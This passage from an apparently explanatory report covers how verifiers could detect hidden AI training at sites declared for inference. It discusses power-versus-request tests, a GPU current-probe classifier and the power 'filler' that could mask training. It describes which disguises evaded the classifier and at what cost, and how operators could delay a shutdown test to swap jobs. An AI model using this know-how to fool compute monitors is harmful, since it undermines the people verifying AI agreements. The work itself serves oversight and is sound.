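A verifier could also test whether the site's power follows its requests. The simplest check is to compare the power readings with the operator's request log, since the two should move together on an inference site. The operator could forge the log, but the verifier could send its own requests at times the operator can't predict. In the simulated 1 MW site, each server that starts working goes from 420 W to about 2,800 W and handles up to 50 conversation requests per second. Raising the site's power by 10 kW, or 1% of its capacity, would therefore take about four more servers and some 200 extra requests per second. The verifier might need several such bursts to distinguish the effect from ordinary variation.

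If the site's power didn't change in response to the requests, they were probably being answered somewhere else. A change would show that some inference runs there, but the rest of the site could still be training. The test also becomes weaker as the site gets busier. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* finds that at high utilisation, larger bursts of requests no longer change power proportionally more.

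### A probe on a single GPU

The features above vary over seconds, hours or days. A verifier with physical access to a GPU's supply cable can measure much faster changes, including those from one part of training that a communication filler wasn't built to cover. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current ten million times per second. The probe is a coil that responds to the magnetic field of a changing current, so it doesn't register steady current or changes slower than 34 Hz. Raising the GPU's average power would therefore not in itself change the recording.

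They recorded 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training, ten times each for five seconds, which gave 680 recordings. Another 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, copying data, multiplying matrices and leaving the GPU idle.

A program then calculated 30 features of each recording. Most of them describe how the signal's energy is spread over different frequencies, and none depends on the signal's overall strength. One random forest classified whether the GPU was doing AI work, and a second separated training from inference. Together they put 97% of the recordings in the right one of the three classes when tested on models absent from their training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time. Most of the useful information lay below 20 kHz, and accuracy was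 still about 95% when readings were taken 256 times less often.

The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, which ends every training iteration and doesn't occur in inference. During the update the GPU mostly moves parameters and gradients to and from memory, so its current fluctuates much less than in the forward and backward passes. Gargiulo and Kulp describe the result as a brief, deep dip in power.

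They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference in another 680 recordings. The table gives the share of training recordings that the program still labelled as training, with 95% intervals over the 17 models.

| Recordings | Program trained on undisguised work only | Program also trained on the other three disguises | Program trained on all four disguises, tested on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
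| Undisguised training | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three of the disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| The hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| The hardest disguise, with an added rule for dips | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The disguises were expensive. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the cost, training ran 28–69% slower than normal.

The added rule for the hardest disguise looks for the update directly. In those recordings the update filled only about 1% of the five seconds, or 50 milliseconds, too little to shift features calculated over the whole recording. The rule takes the strength *e* of the current's fluctuations in half-millisecond steps and compares its lowest 20-millisecond average with its median:

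depth = 1 − min(*e*₂₀) / median(*e*)

In a steady forward or backward pass, the depth is near 0. Under the hardest disguise it was typically about 0.68, meaning the fluctuations fell to about a third of their usual strength. The program changes its label from inference to training if the depth exceeds a threshold of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 and most of the remaining signal lies below 10 kHz. The frequency condition keeps an idle GPU from triggering the rule. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that no calibration recording of inference or non-AI work triggered the rule, but it added some false alarms on recordings held out from calibration.

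Gargiulo and Kulp did not test filler. They used a single GPU, which never waits for others, so there were no communication stalls to fill. They recorded matrix multiplications like those in Firefly, but only without training alongside them, as examples of non-AI work. Filled training would alternate between a training pattern and one the program was trained to label non-AI, so the program might well classify it as non-AI rather than inference. That label would also raise questions at a site that has declared inference.

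There are also no measurements of whether filler covers the dip at the update, which may depend on how the filler decides when to run. Oracle's method starts filler when the GPU's queue is nearly empty. During an update, the GPU is busy moving data and its queue isn't empty, so the filler would probably stay off and leave the dip in place. Meta's smoother stops on a compute unit only when the smoother's own tensor-core instructions slow down. The update makes little use of the tensor cores, so the smoother might keep running. The current would then fluctuate more during the update, but in the filler's pattern rather than that of a forward pass. A recording would be needed to show whether the classifier can distinguish the two.

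Firefly and Meta's smoother slow training by less than 5%, compared with at least 28% for the four disguises. If filler hid the update as well as the stall, it would disguise training from this kind of probe with far less slowdown than those four.

The inference recordings contained only forward passes over whole prompts, as in prefill, with no decode. They used the same batch size as training, so training and inference on each model differed only in the work itself. But decode makes up a large part of real services and, like the update, spends its time moving data in memory. A server that switches from prefill to a low-power stretch of decode might cause a false alarm if the rule mistakes the dip in power for an update. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence so far of how the rule would perform on live inference, and all the recordings came from one GPU.

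Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that the verifier would need physical access to the hardware and would probably have to be on site continuously. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a real agreement would rarely allow this, and that verifiers would have meters on racks or buildings that take around ten readings per second. Even the slowest rate Gargiulo and Kulp tested was almost 4,000 times faster. The capacitors in a rack's power supplies might also hide a 50-millisecond dip from the meter.

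But the verifier wouldn't have to put a probe on every GPU. If a hidden training job occupied 5% of a site's GPUs and the verifier probed 100 GPUs chosen at random, the chance of missing the job would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This works only if the operator doesn't know in advance which GPUs the verifier will choose.

### Is filler itself a sign of training?

Inference has no synchronised power dips, so an inference site has no obvious reason to run filler. If a verifier finds filler at such a site, it might be the best evidence of training there. Ardestani and colleagues and NVIDIA both built their smoothing to counter the power swings of synchronous training, which supports this interpretation.

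How much the discovery should move a verifier depends on how often honest inference sites use filler. Suppose that one in ten sites declared for inference actually trains models, and that 80% of those use filler. If only 5% of the honest sites use it, then

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

of the sites with filler are training. If half of the honest sites use it, the figure falls to 15%. The numbers are invented, and nobody has published how common filler is at inference sites, but the objections to the argument are mostly reasons to think that the honest share might be high.

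Honest operators also use filler to protect the grid, as Meta does openly across a whole region. Meta's filler runs beside training, so its example doesn't weaken filler as a sign of training, but it does show that filler alone isn't evidence of cheating. Training itself may be allowed, since MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, would still permit smaller runs. Filler is therefore unremarkable at a site that has declared training, but it contradicts a declaration that a site does only inference.

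Smoothing built into the GPU weakens the argument more, because it reacts to power, not the kind of work. An inference server would trigger the GB300's power burner whenever requests stopped for long enough, if the operator had left the feature on. The burner runs only briefly and uses little energy, so an operator might leave it on everywhere without thinking about it, and a verifier would learn almost nothing from traces of its use.

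A GB200 power floor near 90% of TDP that stays on for weeks during declared inference is much better evidence of training than a burner that occasionally engages, because it would cost an inference operator a lot of money. Decode draws 40–60% of TDP, so a 90% floor would raise power during decode by 50–125% without improving the service. Even the 65% floor that Microsoft tested would raise it by 8–63%. A cloud provider that rents the same GPUs to all kinds of customers might set one profile for everyone, but its power bill would rise noticeably.

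The remaining objection is that an inference site might in principle want filler for honest reasons. Kimpson and colleagues point out that large batch jobs and dedicated prefill servers can have a training-like cycle. But servers that process documents independently fall out of step, and their power swings then mostly cancel. They would stay in step only if something made them wait for each other, such as a scheduler that hands out documents in rounds and waits for the slowest server. An operator with such a scheduler could show it to the verifier, and could usually remove the swings by staggering the rounds, which costs less than burning power on filler.

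Finding no filler at a training site also proves nothing, because the operator may use batteries or fill the gaps with useful work instead. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) proposes scheduling real inference into the dips that checkpoints cause. It cites a cluster of 2,336 A100s whose power fell from about 0.45 MW to below 0.3 MW. Operators know in advance when checkpoints will happen and can hold back requests that aren't urgent, but communication stalls are too short for this. A site that used this method would run real inference alongside training, so its request log could be entirely accurate and still omit most of what its GPUs do.

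### What to ask an operator who declares filler

A declaration of filler gives the verifier something to check. An operator who says that a site uses filler could reasonably have to supply the following:

- **The reason for it.** The operator can show the utility's limits on power swings and explain which job would break them. At a site that runs only inference, that explanation would be hard to give.
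- **The jobs it accompanies.** Filler for communication stalls should start and end with a particular training job on particular GPUs. The operator can name the job, its approval and its GPUs. Ansari notes that cloud providers already record chip-hours, network layout and power draw for billing and similar purposes, which gives the verifier records to compare.
- **The software or settings.** For a software filler, this means the program itself. For the smoothing that NVIDIA builds into its GPUs, it means the settings of the active profile. On the GB300, the settings are also available through Redfish, a standard protocol for managing servers over a network, so an inspector may not need to go through the customer's software.
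- **Reference recordings.** The operator can run the filler alone, the declared job alone and both together while the verifier records power and counters. A detector trained on these recordings would not have to treat the filler as something unknown.

A verifier would learn the most by asking the site to switch the filler off for a few minutes, at a time the verifier chooses. If regular dips appear, the site is running something synchronous, but if a declared inference site's power stays as irregular as before, the filler was doing little. Switching off the filler across a whole training cluster could disturb the grid, but one rack is enough, because all racks in a synchronous job dip together and a meter on that rack would show the full pattern.

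How hard it is to switch off the filler depends on its kind. An administrator can change the GPU's built-in profile through NVIDIA's management tools. An environment variable controls Meta's smoother at start-up, so switching it off would probably mean restarting the job from a checkpoint. The restart would give the operator an excuse to delay and a chance to swap in a different job. The verifier would need to monitor the rack's power and network traffic from the moment it asks for the filler to be switched off, and to treat a job that ends just then as a reason to return unannounced.
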